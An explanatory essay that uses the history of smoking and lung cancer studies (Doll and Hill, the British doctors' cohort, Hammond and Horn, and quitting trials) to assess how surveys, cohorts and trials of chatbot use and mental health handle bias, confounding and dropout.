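Because only two men with lung cancer had never smoked, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 59. Doll and Hill later added patients from other cities, and in 1952 they reported on 1,357 men in each group. Non-smokers made up 0.5% of the men with lung cancer and 4.5% of the controls, which gives an odds ratio of about 9. The first estimate of 14 was therefore probably too high, but even an odds ratio of 3 would have been a large effect.

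Among women, 41 of the 60 with lung cancer smoked, compared with 28 of the 60 controls, an odds ratio of about 2.5. If smoking takes many years to cause lung cancer, the association should be weaker in women than in men, because women had taken up smoking later.

Among the men, the odds of disease also rose with the amount smoked (a dose-response relationship). The odds ratios here compare each group with non-smokers, and the amounts include pipe tobacco, converted to an equivalent number of cigarettes.

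| Cigarettes a day | Lung cancer | Other diseases | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| 1–4 | 33 | 55 | 8 |
| 5–14 | 250 | 293 | 12 |
| 15–24 | 196 | 190 | 14 |
| 25–49 | 136 | 71 | 26 |
| 50 or more | 32 | 13 | 33 |

All these ratios depend on the same two non-smokers, but the upward trend also appears among smokers alone. The odds of lung cancer were four times as high in men who smoked 50 or more a day as in men who smoked fewer than five.

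One of Doll and Hill's findings did not fit the idea that smoke causes lung cancer. People who inhale should be at greater risk, but 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, compared with 67.2% of the other smokers. Doll and Hill could not explain this. Four later studies of men did find more lung cancer among those who inhaled.

### Whether hospital patients were fair controls

Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic, had warned in 1946 that studies of hospital patients can give misleading results, because people with different habits or illnesses are not equally likely to be admitted. Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer and that 80% of people with each disease smoke. Suppose also that hospitals admit everyone with lung cancer, but only half of the non-smokers and a quarter of the smokers with other diseases. Then 80% of the cases will be smokers,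 compared with 67% of the controls. The odds ratio will be 4 / 2, or 2, even though smoking has no effect on lung cancer in this example.

This bias could produce an odds ratio of 14 only if non-smokers with other diseases were 14 times as likely to enter hospital as smokers with the same diseases. Doll and Hill thought it unlikely, because it would have to apply to every disease except lung cancer. They compared smoking among patients with other cancers, heart disease, stomach and bowel disease, other lung disease and all remaining conditions, and found no significant differences. They also found that lung cancer patients were more likely than the comparison patients to come from small towns and the countryside, where people smoked less than in London, which would have weakened the association.

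The researchers did make a mistake in choosing controls, but it too made smoking look safer than it was. Doll (2000), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, recalled that the controls included people with heart attacks and chronic bronchitis, which hardly anyone then blamed on smoking. Smoking had put some of these people in hospital, so the controls included too many smokers.

Another way to answer Berkson's objection is to find controls outside hospitals. Mills and Porter did this in 1950, comparing 444 people who had died of respiratory cancer in Cincinnati and Detroit with 430 residents of Columbus, Ohio. Non-smokers made up 7% of the dead and 31% of the residents, which gives an odds ratio for smoking of between 5 and 6. The study had other weaknesses, since it compared different cities and relied on relatives' memories, but hospital admissions could not explain the result.

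### Memory, interviewers and a lucky mistake

People who are ill often search their past for a cause. If patients with lung cancer remembered or admitted more of their smoking than other patients did, the odds ratio would be too high. This error is called recall bias. Most of Doll and Hill's lung cancer patients did not know they had cancer, but they knew something was wrong with their lungs. The 335 patients with other respiratory diseases knew this too, yet they did not report unusually heavy smoking. Of these, 34 reported smoking 25 or more cigarettes a day, compared with about 38 expected from the smoking habits of other patients of the same age and sex.

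Interviewer bias was a more serious threat. Doll and Hill had hoped to keep the site of each cancer from the interviewers, but the notification form or a nurse usually revealed it. The interviewers knew the site for all but 61 of 1,732 patients. They might have questioned people harder about smoking when they believed the diagnosis was lung cancer.

A way to test this turned up by accident. Hospitals had notified Doll and Hill of many patients with suspected lung cancer who turned out not to have it. The interviewers had questioned 209 such patients in the belief that they did. If that belief had inflated the smoking histories, these patients should have looked like heavy smokers. In fact they looked like everyone else who did not have lung cancer:

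| Cigarettes a day | Patients wrongly thought to have lung cancer | Number expected if they smoked like all patients without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | 36.8 |
| 1–4 | 25 | 20.4 |
| 5–14 | 83 | 82.0 |
| 15–24 | 50 | 48.8 |
| 25 or more | 16 | 20.8 |

This is the best evidence in the paper. It answers the objection that the interviewers' expectations biased the results. It also partly answers the same objection about the patients' expectations, since many of the 209 were in hospital for an examination of their airways. Doll remembered noticing, well before the analysis, that suspected lung cancer was seldom confirmed in non-smokers. Doctors might have confirmed lung cancer more readily in smokers, but few doctors then believed that smoking and lung cancer were linked, and an operation, biopsy or autopsy had confirmed 489 of the 709 diagnoses.

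Some other studies used smoking histories from routine hospital interviews, which should have been less prone to bias, and found much weaker associations. Levin and colleagues (1950) used histories that staff had taken before the diagnosis. About 16% of the patients with lung cancer were non-smokers, against 22% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of only about 1.5. Figures that Doll and Hill quote from a similar study by Schrek and colleagues give an odds ratio of 1.8.

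Inaccurate hospital notes could explain this, as could special interviews that exaggerated the link. Doll and Hill met a man whose notes called him a non-smoker, although he had smoked very heavily until a few years before. If notes had wrongly described 10% of the smokers in *both* of Doll and Hill's groups as non-smokers, the men with lung cancer would have included about 67 apparent non-smokers instead of 2, and the controls about 89 instead of 27. When nearly everyone smokes, a small error like this can hide a very large effect. Here it would have reduced the odds ratio from 14 to 1.4.

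Doll and Hill also considered whether lung cancer might lead people to smoke. They rejected this because patients had always started smoking before their symptoms appeared, usually by decades. They could not think of anything that might cause both smoking and lung cancer, though the statistician Ronald Fisher later proposed that genes caused both. They concluded that smoking was "an important factor" in producing lung cancer.

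Before the study, Doll thought that cars or tarred roads were the most likely cause of lung cancer, but the results led him to give up smoking in 1949. Most of the senior doctors and cancer researchers advising the Ministry of Health were not convinced, and they recommended against publicising the findings for fear of scaring people.

### Surveys of chatbot users

Much of the evidence on chatbots and mental health comes from one-off surveys that measure people's use and symptoms at the same time. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025, about 10% of whom used generative AI every day. On the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale that runs from 0 to 27, people who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher than non-users, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and income. Daily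 users also had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depressive symptoms (odds ratio 1.29, confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46).

If 20% of non-users had symptoms that serious, an odds ratio of 1.29 would mean that about 24% of daily users did. Among daily users, there was no sign that more use went with worse symptoms. People who used AI several times a day scored 0.86 points above non-users, a slightly smaller difference than for people who used it once a day, although the confidence intervals overlap. The survey asked whether people used AI for work, school or personal purposes, but it did not separate conversations about personal troubles from requests for recipes.

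In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, the psychologist Chris Ferguson called the correlations too trivial to worry about. He would be right if chatbots did not cause the symptoms, but if they did, four more people in every 100 daily users would have at least moderate symptoms because of them, or about a million American adults.

Ferguson's other objection is stronger. He pointed out that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which could create a correlation where none exists. This recall bias differs from the careless hospital notes, where errors were equally common in both groups and so would usually hide an effect rather than create one. An odds ratio of 1.29 is close enough to 1 that a small amount of either kind of error could change the conclusion.

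Even if the association is real, depression might have led to AI use, or something like social isolation might have led to both, as the behavioural scientist David Ellis said in the same article. In the earlier invented example of lonely chatbot users, loneliness alone produced a relative risk of 1.75, well above what Perlis and colleagues found. They wrote that further work was needed to find out whether the association is causal.

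A survey of young adults raises the same problem for psychosis. Buck and Maheux, in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through a website for paid research volunteers in July 2025 and analysed 952 of them. A questionnaire on unusual experiences, such as suspicious thoughts or hearing things, put 28% at elevated risk of psychosis. They were no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot, but those who had tried one used it more intensively:

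| Chatbot use | Elevated risk | Low risk | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% | 2.56 (1.71–3.83) |
| Six or more conversations on a day of use | 18.0% | 9.5% | 2.10 (1.36–3.25) |
| Used on the day of the survey | 42.7% | 30.5% | 1.70 (1.25–2.32) |
| More than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% | 1.32 (0.84–2.08) |

The paper's abstract lists use for more than 30 minutes among the significant differences, but the results do not support this. The discrepancy matters because many case reports describe very long conversations. The survey does not rule out a link with long sessions, however, because the interval extends to a doubling of the odds.

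The calculation is the same as in a case-control study, because Buck and Maheux split people by their symptoms and then compared their habits. But the "cases" were not ill. A high score means only that a clinical assessment is more likely to find a person at risk, and 28% is far more than the share of young people who develop psychosis. The survey also did not establish whether the unusual experiences or the heavy use came first. Doll and Hill's patients could say that they had smoked since they were young men, long before they coughed. Someone who has felt suspicious of other people for years may now talk to ChatGPT several times a day because they prefer it to people.

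Buck and Maheux found larger differences when they asked what people believed about AI. For example, 17.0% of the elevated-risk group and 3.1% of the others agreed that AI gave them facts about how people were working to harm them, an odds ratio of 6.3. But the questionnaire that defined the groups already measured suspicious thinking, so people with high scores were likely to agree with suspicious statements about almost anything. The result shows that chatbots have become part of some young people's unusual beliefs, but it is not evidence that chatbots cause those beliefs.

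### A case-control study of chatbots

A sound study would select patients by their illness, regardless of anything about AI in their notes. For psychosis, researchers could recruit everyone in a region who came to psychiatric services with a first episode. They would leave out people who had been ill for years, because a long illness changes how people spend their time. They would interview patients and relatives to establish when the first symptoms appeared, which may be long before the diagnosis.

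The controls should come from the same region as the cases and match them in age and sex. Ideally, they would be chosen at random from a register of residents or of family doctors' patients. Volunteers from an online research site would be unsuitable because they probably use chatbots more than most people. A second control group could be people newly diagnosed with a physical illness, who would have similar reasons to look back over their lives. People with depression would be a poor choice because, if chatbots also cause depression, using them as controls would understate the effect on psychosis, just as including the bronchitis patients understated the effect of smoking.

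The greatest advantage over the tobacco studies would be the record of exposure. Doll and Hill had to rely on patients' memories, but chatbot accounts can store dated conversations. With permission, researchers could see how many hours a person used a chatbot, at what time of night, which model they used and what they talked about. The people who classified the conversations should not know who had become ill. That would be difficult to hide if some messages contained obvious delusions, but a computer could still count the hours of use.

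Researchers should count only chatbot use before the first symptoms. If a patient's symptoms began on 1 July, they might measure use from October to March and ignore April to June, when the illness may have been developing unnoticed. They would use the same dates for the matched control, because a chatbot can change from one month to the next. They should also try longer and shorter gaps. If the odds ratio shrank as the gap grew, early symptoms might have caused the heavy use, but a chatbot that does harm within weeks would produce the same pattern. Lung cancer researchers had an easier task, because smoking began long before the disease.

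Consent could bias the comparison as much as hospital admission did in Berkson's example. Suppose that heavy use has no effect and that 10% of both patients and controls are heavy users. Suppose also that 60% of the patients who are heavy users share their logs, because they or their families blame the chatbot, but only 30% of the other patients do. If controls agree at the same rate whatever their use, the odds ratio will be 2 instead of 1. No patient refused to be interviewed by Doll and Hill's team, but many people would refuse to let a stranger read their conversations, and someone with paranoid delusions has an additional reason to refuse. More people would probably take part if researchers asked only for total hours of use.

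A chatbot study could deliberately include the comparison that Doll and Hill got by accident from misdiagnosed patients. Psychiatric services see some people with a suspected first episode who turn out not to have psychosis. If those people had used chatbots no more than the controls, while patients with confirmed psychosis had used them much more, differences in who gets referred or who agrees to take part could not easily explain the result.

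The difference between patients and controls would be much less dramatic than in the tobacco studies. If 5% of controls were heavy users and heavy use doubled the risk of psychosis, about 9.5% of patients would be heavy users. A few misclassified accounts, or a moderate difference in consent rates between the two groups, could create or hide a gap of that size.

Suicide attempts are easier to study than psychosis in one respect, because doctors usually know when they happened. Cases could be people treated in emergency departments after an attempt, who could give consent themselves. But comparing them only with the general population would exaggerate the risk, because people in despair may turn to a chatbot for help. Researchers would also need controls in a similar crisis, such as people who came to the same departments with suicidal thoughts but had not made an attempt. However, this comparison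 would miss any harm the chatbot did by helping to cause the suicidal thoughts.

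## Following users over time

In a cohort study, researchers ask people how much they smoke or how often they use a chatbot, and then record who falls ill. This removes recall bias, because a doctor who described his smoking in 1951 could not have been influenced by a cancer that appeared in 1955. It also removes the risk that interviewers question people more closely when they know the diagnosis.

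A cohort study also gives absolute risks, which a case-control study usually cannot. Researchers know how many people they followed and for how long, so they can calculate deaths per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person followed for one year. They can also find harm they were not looking for, whereas a case-control study has to begin with a particular disease. But confounding remains, and new problems arise when people refuse to join or lose touch with the researchers after joining.

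### The British doctors

In October 1951 Doll and Hill posted a few simple questions about smoking to almost 60,000 British doctors. Two-thirds replied, including 34,439 men, of whom 17% had never smoked.

Doll, Peto and colleagues (2004), in *Mortality in relation to smoking*, say the study used doctors mainly because they were easy to trace, since they had to stay on the medical register to keep practising. Doctors might also take more trouble than other people to describe their smoking accurately, and because they had good medical care, the causes on their death certificates should be fairly reliable. Boyle (2005), in *Tobacco smoking and the British doctors' cohort*, calls the choice "quite ingenious".

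The researchers tracked the doctors through state records and personal inquiries. Over 50 years they withdrew 2,459 men who had moved abroad, 467 who wanted no more questionnaires and 17 struck off for misconduct. Of the other 31,496, they lost track of only 248, so follow-up was 99.2% complete. They also found the cause of 98.9% of the deaths. A doctor who ignored a later questionnaire stayed in the study, because his death would still appear in the records.

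Doll and Hill (1954), in *The mortality of doctors in relation to their smoking habits*, published preliminary results after less than three years, and these confirmed the excess of lung cancer among smokers. Their 1956 report covered four and a half years and 1,714 deaths among men aged 35 and over, 84 of them from lung cancer. Burney (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a statement by the US Surgeon General of the day, gives the death rates, adjusted for age:

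| Smoking habit | Lung cancer deaths per 100,000 men a year | Relative to non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 7 | 1 |
| Light smokers | 47 | 7 |
| Moderate smokers | 86 | 12 |
| Heavy smokers (more than 25 cigarettes a day) | 166 | 24 |

These ratios are close to the odds ratios from the London hospitals, which ranged from 8 to 33. If patients' memories or interviewers' suspicions had produced the hospital result, the association should have shrunk or vanished when Doll and Hill questioned doctors before they fell ill. It did not, which was the strongest evidence so far against the criticisms of the case-control studies.

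The exact ratios are uncertain because the non-smokers' rate of 7 can represent no more than about two deaths. Longer follow-up gave a better estimate. Over the 50 years, 218 continuing cigarette smokers died of lung cancer, about 16 times the number expected at non-smokers' rates. The absolute figures were also new. Heavy smokers had 159 more lung cancer deaths per 100,000 a year than non-smokers, or one additional death a year for about every 630 heavy smokers.

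Berkson, who had criticised the hospital studies, also objected to the cohort studies. He constructed an example in which smoking had no effect on death and 71% of people replied. Many sick people refused to take part whether they smoked or not, and healthy smokers refused more often than healthy non-smokers. The smokers who replied therefore included a larger share of sick people than the non-smokers who replied, and they died at 1.5 times the rate.

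This was a reasonable worry, since the doctors who did not reply smoked more than the others and had a higher death rate. But the bias is too small to explain the result for lung cancer. Even under rather extreme assumptions, it would turn a true ratio of about 7 into an apparent ratio of 10. The bias should also fade as the men who were already sick in 1951 die, but the doctors' excess deaths continued for half a century.

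### Hammond and Horn's volunteers

In the United States, Hammond and Horn used volunteers instead of a professional register. According to Mendes, in *The Study That Helped Spur the U.S. Stop-Smoking Movement*, they enlisted 22,000 American Cancer Society volunteers in January 1952 to question men aged 50 to 69 about their smoking. Each volunteer kept track of 5 to 10 men and recorded each man as "alive", "dead" or "don't know" at every follow-up. Hammond and Horn obtained the death certificates.

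Hammond and Horn recruited 187,783 white men. Because these men were older than most of the British doctors and far more numerous, deaths accumulated quickly enough for the results to be published after about 20 months. Both researchers had been heavy cigarette smokers but had switched to pipes by the time they presented the results in June 1954. They concluded that cigarettes caused lung cancer and coronary heart disease.

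After 44 months, 448 of the men had died of lung cancer. The death rate was 12.8 per 100,000 a year in men who had never smoked and about 10 times as high, 127.2, in men who had smoked only cigarettes. Hammond and Horn then counted only well-established cases that had been confirmed under a microscope, and excluded adenocarcinoma. For these cases, the rate was 3.4 in men who had never smoked, 51.4 in men who smoked less than half a pack a day, 59.3 at half a pack to a pack, 143.9 at one to two packs and 217.3 at more than two.

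The highest of these rates is 64 times the lowest, though the lowest is based on only four deaths. The ratio probably rose with stricter diagnosis because the looser category included other diseases that smoking affects less or not at all. Inaccurate diagnoses, like inaccurate smoking histories, can therefore hide much of a real effect.

Lung cancer was a minor part of the harm. Among the regular cigarette smokers, 7,316 died from all causes, compared with 4,651 expected at the rates of men who had never smoked. Coronary heart disease accounted for 52.1% of the 2,665 additional deaths and lung cancer for 13.5%.

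Burney quotes Berkson arguing that an association with so many unrelated diseases was probably "spurious", the product of subtle biases. *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005), a later analysis of the doctors' cancers, found significant associations with 11 of the 13 types of cancer in men that the International Agency for Research on Cancer attributes to smoking. It found no association with a group of other cancers, which caused 638 deaths. A bias that made smokers look sicklier in general should have affected those cancers too, so Berkson's explanation is hard to believe.

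The American study had weaknesses that the British one did not. The volunteers recruited their own acquaintances, seem to have passed over men who were ill, and could not always find out who had died. But these faults and the British doctors' non-response would be unlikely to produce the same steep gradient by accident. A third cohort, Harold Dorn's study of 249,000 holders of US government life insurance, also found about ten times as much lung cancer in regular cigarette smokers as in non-smokers.

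Later cohort studies used other measures of dose. In two of them, men who had started smoking cigarettes before age 20 died at about twice the rate of non-smokers, and those who had started after 25 died at about 1.35 times the rate. Hammond also asked about inhaling in his later study of men in 25 states. Cigarette smokers who said they did not inhale died at 1.49 times the non-smokers' rate, and those who inhaled deeply died at 2.20 times the rate. Doll and Hill had expected to find this pattern in the London hospitals but did not.

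### Smokers who gave up

If smoking causes lung cancer, giving up should reduce the risk. Doll and Hill reported in 1956 that the risk was lower in men who had given up, especially those who had stopped at least ten years earlier. In Hammond and Horn's study, men who smoked less than a pack a day had a rate of 57.6 well-established lung cancers per 100,000. The rate was 8.3 in men who had smoked at that level but had stopped at least ten years earlier.

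Recent quitters looked very different. This table gives death rates from all causes in Hammond and Horn's study, relative to men who had never smoked:

| | Fewer than 20 cigarettes a day | 20 or more a day |
|---|---|---|
| Still smoking | 1.61 | 2.02 |
| Stopped less than a year ago | 2.04 | 2.69 |
| Stopped 1–9 years ago | 1.30 | 1.82 |
| Stopped 10 or more years ago | 1.08 | 1.50 |

Many men had given up cigarettes because they were ill, which makes quitting look dangerous in the first two rows. In the 25-state study, over 60% of those who had stopped within the past year named a disease or physical complaint as one of their reasons. Doll and colleagues saw the same reverse causation among doctors who stopped at ages 55 to 64.

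Comparing people who recently quit chatbots with people who still use them could make chatbots look more or less harmful than they are. Some people quit because a crisis has put them in hospital, and others because they have made new friends. Researchers would learn little about the chatbot's effects from the comparison unless they knew why people had stopped.

Researchers can get around the problem by looking at everyone together instead of comparing quitters with smokers. Many British doctors gave up smoking in the 1950s and 1960s. In their report on the study's first 20 years, Doll and Peto (1976) found that lung cancer became relatively less common among the doctors over time, while other cancers did not. Illness might determine which doctors gave up, but it can't explain why lung cancer in particular declined in the whole group.

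The doctors chose for themselves whether to quit, unlike the smokers whom later randomised trials assigned to quit. Still, those who quit and those who continued had similar weight and blood pressure, and differed only moderately in how much they drank. Compared with men who kept smoking, those who stopped at 60 gained about 3 years of life. Stopping at 50 gained them about 6 years, at 40 about 9 and at 30 about 10.

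### Why the first twenty years misled

The early cohort studies showed that smoking kills but badly underestimated its death toll. In the 1950s, among doctors in their seventies and eighties, smokers died at only 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers. By the 1990s, the ratio for men of the same age was 2.83.

Older smokers in the 1950s were born around 1875 and grew up before cigarettes were common, while those in the 1990s were born around 1915 and had smoked cigarettes since their youth. The next generation smoked even more when they started, because the armed forces supplied conscripts with cheap cigarettes from 1939. Among doctors born in the 1920s, 43% of continuing smokers died between the ages of 35 and 69, compared with 15% of non-smokers. Doll and colleagues estimate that smoking would eventually kill about two-thirds of the persistent smokers born in that decade, and about half of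 those born in 1900–1909.

A study of people who first met an exposure as adults can therefore produce findings that are accurate for them but don't hold for their children. The men over 70 in the 1950s had smoked for decades, but they were still the wrong group to study for the full effect of smoking. Every adult in today's chatbot cohorts grew up before ChatGPT existed. *Tobacco smoking and the risk of Parkinson disease* used deaths among the British doctors up to November 2016, 65 years after the first questionnaire.

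### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

The longest chatbot cohorts have run for about a year. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They tested whether people who used chatbots socially became lonelier, and whether lonely people came to use chatbots more.

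The result depended on the measure of loneliness. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased emotional isolation later, as measured by a single question. It did not significantly predict a loss of social connection on a broader and more stable scale, but people who felt less connected on that scale went on to use chatbots more.

Both could be true, with lonely people seeking out chatbots that then make them lonelier. Folk and Dunn favour this reading, but call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. The result on the broader scale deserves more weight because a single question is a noisy measure, and researchers who try several measures are more likely to find an association by chance. But a single question might pick up a narrow kind of loneliness that the longer scale averages away, so researchers repeating the study should specify their main measure in advance.

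Even a firm finding that chatbot use precedes harm would leave room for confounding. Suppose someone's marriage ends in March, they start talking to a chatbot every night in April, and by September they feel isolated. The divorce may have caused both the chatbot use and the isolation. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* also notes that all the findings rely on self-reports.

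### Character.AI users a year later

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They asked how intensively people used the service, whether they used it for companionship and how much they confided in it. An average of 12 months later, 439 people answered again, and 108 of them had stopped using chatbots.

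None of the three measures at the start directly predicted well-being a year later, once the analysis adjusted for well-being at the start and chatbot use at the end. For intensity of use, the direct association was −0.03 (p = 0.509), so users who were one standard deviation more intensive, a typical difference between people, ended up 0.03 standard deviations lower in well-being on average. The p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.06, which excludes a large direct effect but not a small one.

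Zhang and colleagues did find small indirect associations, of −0.02 or −0.03. They calculated these by multiplying the association between chatbot use at the start and use at the end by the association between use and well-being, both measured at the end. The product is negative because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and people who were heavy users at the end had slightly lower well-being.

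The first number relates answers from an earlier survey to answers from a later one, but the second relates answers from the same survey. For example, two users might start out alike, until one loses her job in the tenth month, becomes unhappy and spends her evenings on Character.AI. At the second survey she reports more chatbot use and lower well-being than the other user. Her answers then add to the measured link between sustained use and lower well-being, although her unhappiness came first. Adjusting for answers to the first survey does not correct this, because she was not yet unhappy then.

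The same problem affects the link between heavier use and less time with other people (an association of −0.17), which Zhang and colleagues give as the main explanation for the lower well-being. They asked about time spent with people in person only at the second survey, so they could not tell whether it had fallen during the year or whether these users had always seen few people. With a third survey, researchers could check whether use at the second predicts a change in time spent with people by the third.

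The study would also miss harm that occurred before it began. About half the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year when they joined. If a companion chatbot lowered people's well-being in the first few months and then had no further effect, their well-being would already be low at the first survey, and adjusting for that initial level would remove the harm from the results. The doctors had also smoked for years before 1951, but this did not hide the effect, because the risk of lung cancer keeps rising as people continue to smoke.

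### Copying a trial that nobody ran

Target trial emulation tries to make observational studies more rigorous. Researchers write down the randomised trial they would like to run, and then copy each part of it as closely as existing data allow. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, did this with three waves of a large American survey:

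| Part of the trial | In an ideal trial | In the emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults who agree to join | 19,099 adults who took the survey |
| Treatment | Frequent AI use | AI use at least several times a week, as 2,862 people (15.0%) reported |
| Comparison | Little or no AI use | Less frequent use or none |
| Assignment | By chance | By people's own choice, with statistical weights to make the groups comparable |
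| Follow-up | Everyone, for a fixed time | 3,109 people (16.3%), within a period of under seven months |
| Outcome | Change in depression | Change in PHQ-9 score |

Weighting takes the place of assigning people to groups by coin toss. If frequent users are younger than non-users, for example, the analysis can give more weight to older frequent users and younger non-users until the two groups have similar ages. This works only for characteristics that the survey measured, whereas a coin toss would also balance the unmeasured ones.

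Relative to other people's scores, frequent users' scores changed by 0.18 points toward fewer symptoms, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to 0.59. The study therefore found no sign that AI use worsens depression. If its assumptions hold, it excludes an average increase of more than 0.59 points and an average decrease of more than 0.94. Each PHQ-9 question is scored from 0 to 3 in whole points, so even the largest average increase in that range is smaller than a one-point change on one question.

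In the one-off survey by Perlis and colleagues, daily users scored about a point higher than non-users. If AI had caused a difference of that size within a few months, the emulation would probably have detected it. Reverse causation or confounding is now a more likely explanation for much of that gap, although the emulation cannot rule out harm that built up before it started.

An average can also hide serious harm to a minority. If AI use made one in 20 frequent users worse by 10 points and did not affect the others, the average would rise by 0.5 points, which is still inside the interval. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups of people who responded differently and found no significant evidence of any (p = 0.81). But they could find a vulnerable group only if the survey covered whatever makes its members vulnerable. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot exclude harm to vulnerable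 people.

The study is far too small to detect rare outcomes. It had about 470 frequent users at follow-up, if they returned at the same rate as everyone else. At the rate assumed earlier, 25 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of cases among them in half a year would be about 0.06, or 0.12 if AI use doubled the risk. Either way, there would almost certainly be no cases in this group, and a depression scale would not identify them anyway.

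The use it measured was also mild and brief compared with the use that worries psychiatrists. The survey counted any generative AI use for work, school or personal reasons, so someone who used AI to summarise reports four times a week counted as a frequent user. It ended on 8 January 2025, three months before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The finding therefore applies to ordinary use of the 2024 products over a few months.

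The low rate of return is harder to interpret. If most of the missing 84% just did not happen to take a later survey, their absence causes little bias. But suppose that AI use made 10% of frequent users 10 points worse, an average increase of 1 point across all frequent users, and that these people were half as likely to return as the others. They would make up only about 5% of the frequent users who returned, so the study would measure an average increase of about half a point and report no significant effect. Weighting by the characteristics recorded in the earlier survey cannot correct this, because these people became worse after it.

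### How the chatbot cohorts compare

| | Doctors' study | Zhang and colleagues | Perlis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 50 years | About 1 year | Under 7 months |
| People at the start | 34,439 men | 1,182 | 19,099 |
| Followed up | 99.2%, apart from men withdrawn | 37.1% | 16.3% |
| Exposure | Type and amount of tobacco, updated five times | Intensity, companionship and confiding | Frequency of any generative AI use |
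| Outcome | Death and its cause | Well-being questionnaire | Depression questionnaire |

A year of follow-up may be enough to detect harms that appear within months, as loneliness and delusions probably would. Detecting depression that takes several years to develop would require longer follow-up.

Dropout is a more serious weakness than length. In the Character.AI study, most of the people who disappeared had left Prolific, which may have had nothing to do with chatbots. But the most intensive users were less likely to return, so the study lost many of the people who mattered most. Participants with low well-being were more likely to return. Zhang and colleagues used a statistical correction for such differences, but acknowledge that it cannot remove bias from things they did not measure. By contrast, the doctors in the smoking study were richer and healthier than other British men, but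 this mattered little because the study compared doctors who smoked with doctors who did not.

Self-reported smoking was also a rough measure. In the 1956 report, heavy smokers had 24 times the non-smokers' rate of lung cancer, but those who had kept smoking more than 25 cigarettes a day since the study began had nearly 40 times the non-smokers' rate. The first figure was probably lower because it included men who had given up. Chatbot use changes faster than smoking did. A quarter of the returning Character.AI users had stopped within a year, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell how the company had changed the product in the meantime. A study that asks about use once a year will misclassify many people, so it will usually underestimate any effect.

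The smoking and chatbot cohorts differ most in the outcomes they measure. Jha's review of smoking concentrates on deaths because researchers misclassify them less often than non-fatal illness. A doctor's mood also could not bias the record of his death. In the chatbot cohorts, the same person reports both the chatbot use and the loneliness or depression, and someone having a bad week may exaggerate both. Loneliness leaves no independent record like a death certificate, but psychosis and suicide attempts often leave hospital records, which exist whether or not the patient answers another survey.

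## Randomised experiments

In the studies discussed so far, people chose how much to smoke or how often to use a chatbot, and whatever influenced that choice could also have affected their health. A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance. Lonely people are as likely as sociable ones to be put in a given group, so the groups differ at the start only by luck.

In the earlier invented example, chatbots had no effect, but heavy users became depressed 1.75 times as often as non-users because more of them were lonely. Suppose instead that 2,000 people, 800 of them lonely, join a trial, and a computer picks half of the participants at random to use a chatbot heavily. Each half will contain about 400 lonely people (almost always between 370 and 430). At the earlier rates, 20% for lonely people and 5% for others, about 11% of each half will become depressed, so the relative risk will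 be close to 1, as it should be when chatbots have no effect. Randomisation balances loneliness even if the researchers never measure it or think of it, and it also balances genes, debts and unhappy childhoods.

Randomisation makes the groups alike only on average. In a trial of 20 people, 8 of them lonely, one of the two groups of ten would get at least six of the lonely people about one time in six. Randomisation also protects only the comparison between the randomly assigned groups. If researchers compare people by what they did after being assigned, they are again comparing people who made different choices.

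### Trials of help with quitting

Researchers could randomly choose which smokers got help with stopping, but they could not randomly assign people to smoke for decades. Researchers who suspected that cigarettes caused cancer could not ethically ask teenagers to start smoking. Even researchers who thought cigarettes were harmless would have needed thousands of people to smoke for 30 years and thousands of others never to smoke, whatever each person preferred.

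In the Whitehall trial, British researchers did this with 1,445 male smokers aged 40 to 59 who were at high risk of heart and lung disease. They advised 714 of the men to stop smoking and left the other 731 to their normal care. After a year the advised men reported smoking a quarter as much as the others, and over ten years they reported smoking about half as much. The ten-year results came out in 1982:

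| Cause of death | Advised to stop | Normal care | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 49 | 62 | 0.8 (0.6–1.2) |
| Lung cancer | 18 | 24 | 0.8 (0.4–1.4) |
| Other cancers | 28 | 12 | 2.4 (1.2–4.7) |

Fewer of the advised men died of heart disease and lung cancer, as expected if smoking causes both, but chance could easily have produced either difference. The trial's clearest result was that deaths from other cancers were more than twice as common among the advised men. It is very hard to believe that the advice caused this, since the British doctors' study linked smoking with higher rates of many other cancers. The most likely explanation is chance, because researchers who compare several causes of death will sometimes find a large difference in one of them.

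American researchers recruited more people for the Lung Health Study, which began in 1986. It had 5,279 participants in three groups, according to European Medical Journal's *Quitting Smoking Adds Years to Life, Study Confirms*. Two groups got a programme to help them stop smoking, and the third got usual care. Death rates were similar after five years, according to AAFP's *Tips from Other Journals*, a digest for family doctors. After 14.5 years, there had been 8.8 deaths per 1,000 people a year with the programme and 10.4 without it, a reduction of 15%. Innovations Report's *14-year study finds that quitting smoking adds years to life* describes this as the first experiment to show that stopping smoking lengthens life. The result appeared in 2005, 41 years after the Surgeon General's committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer.

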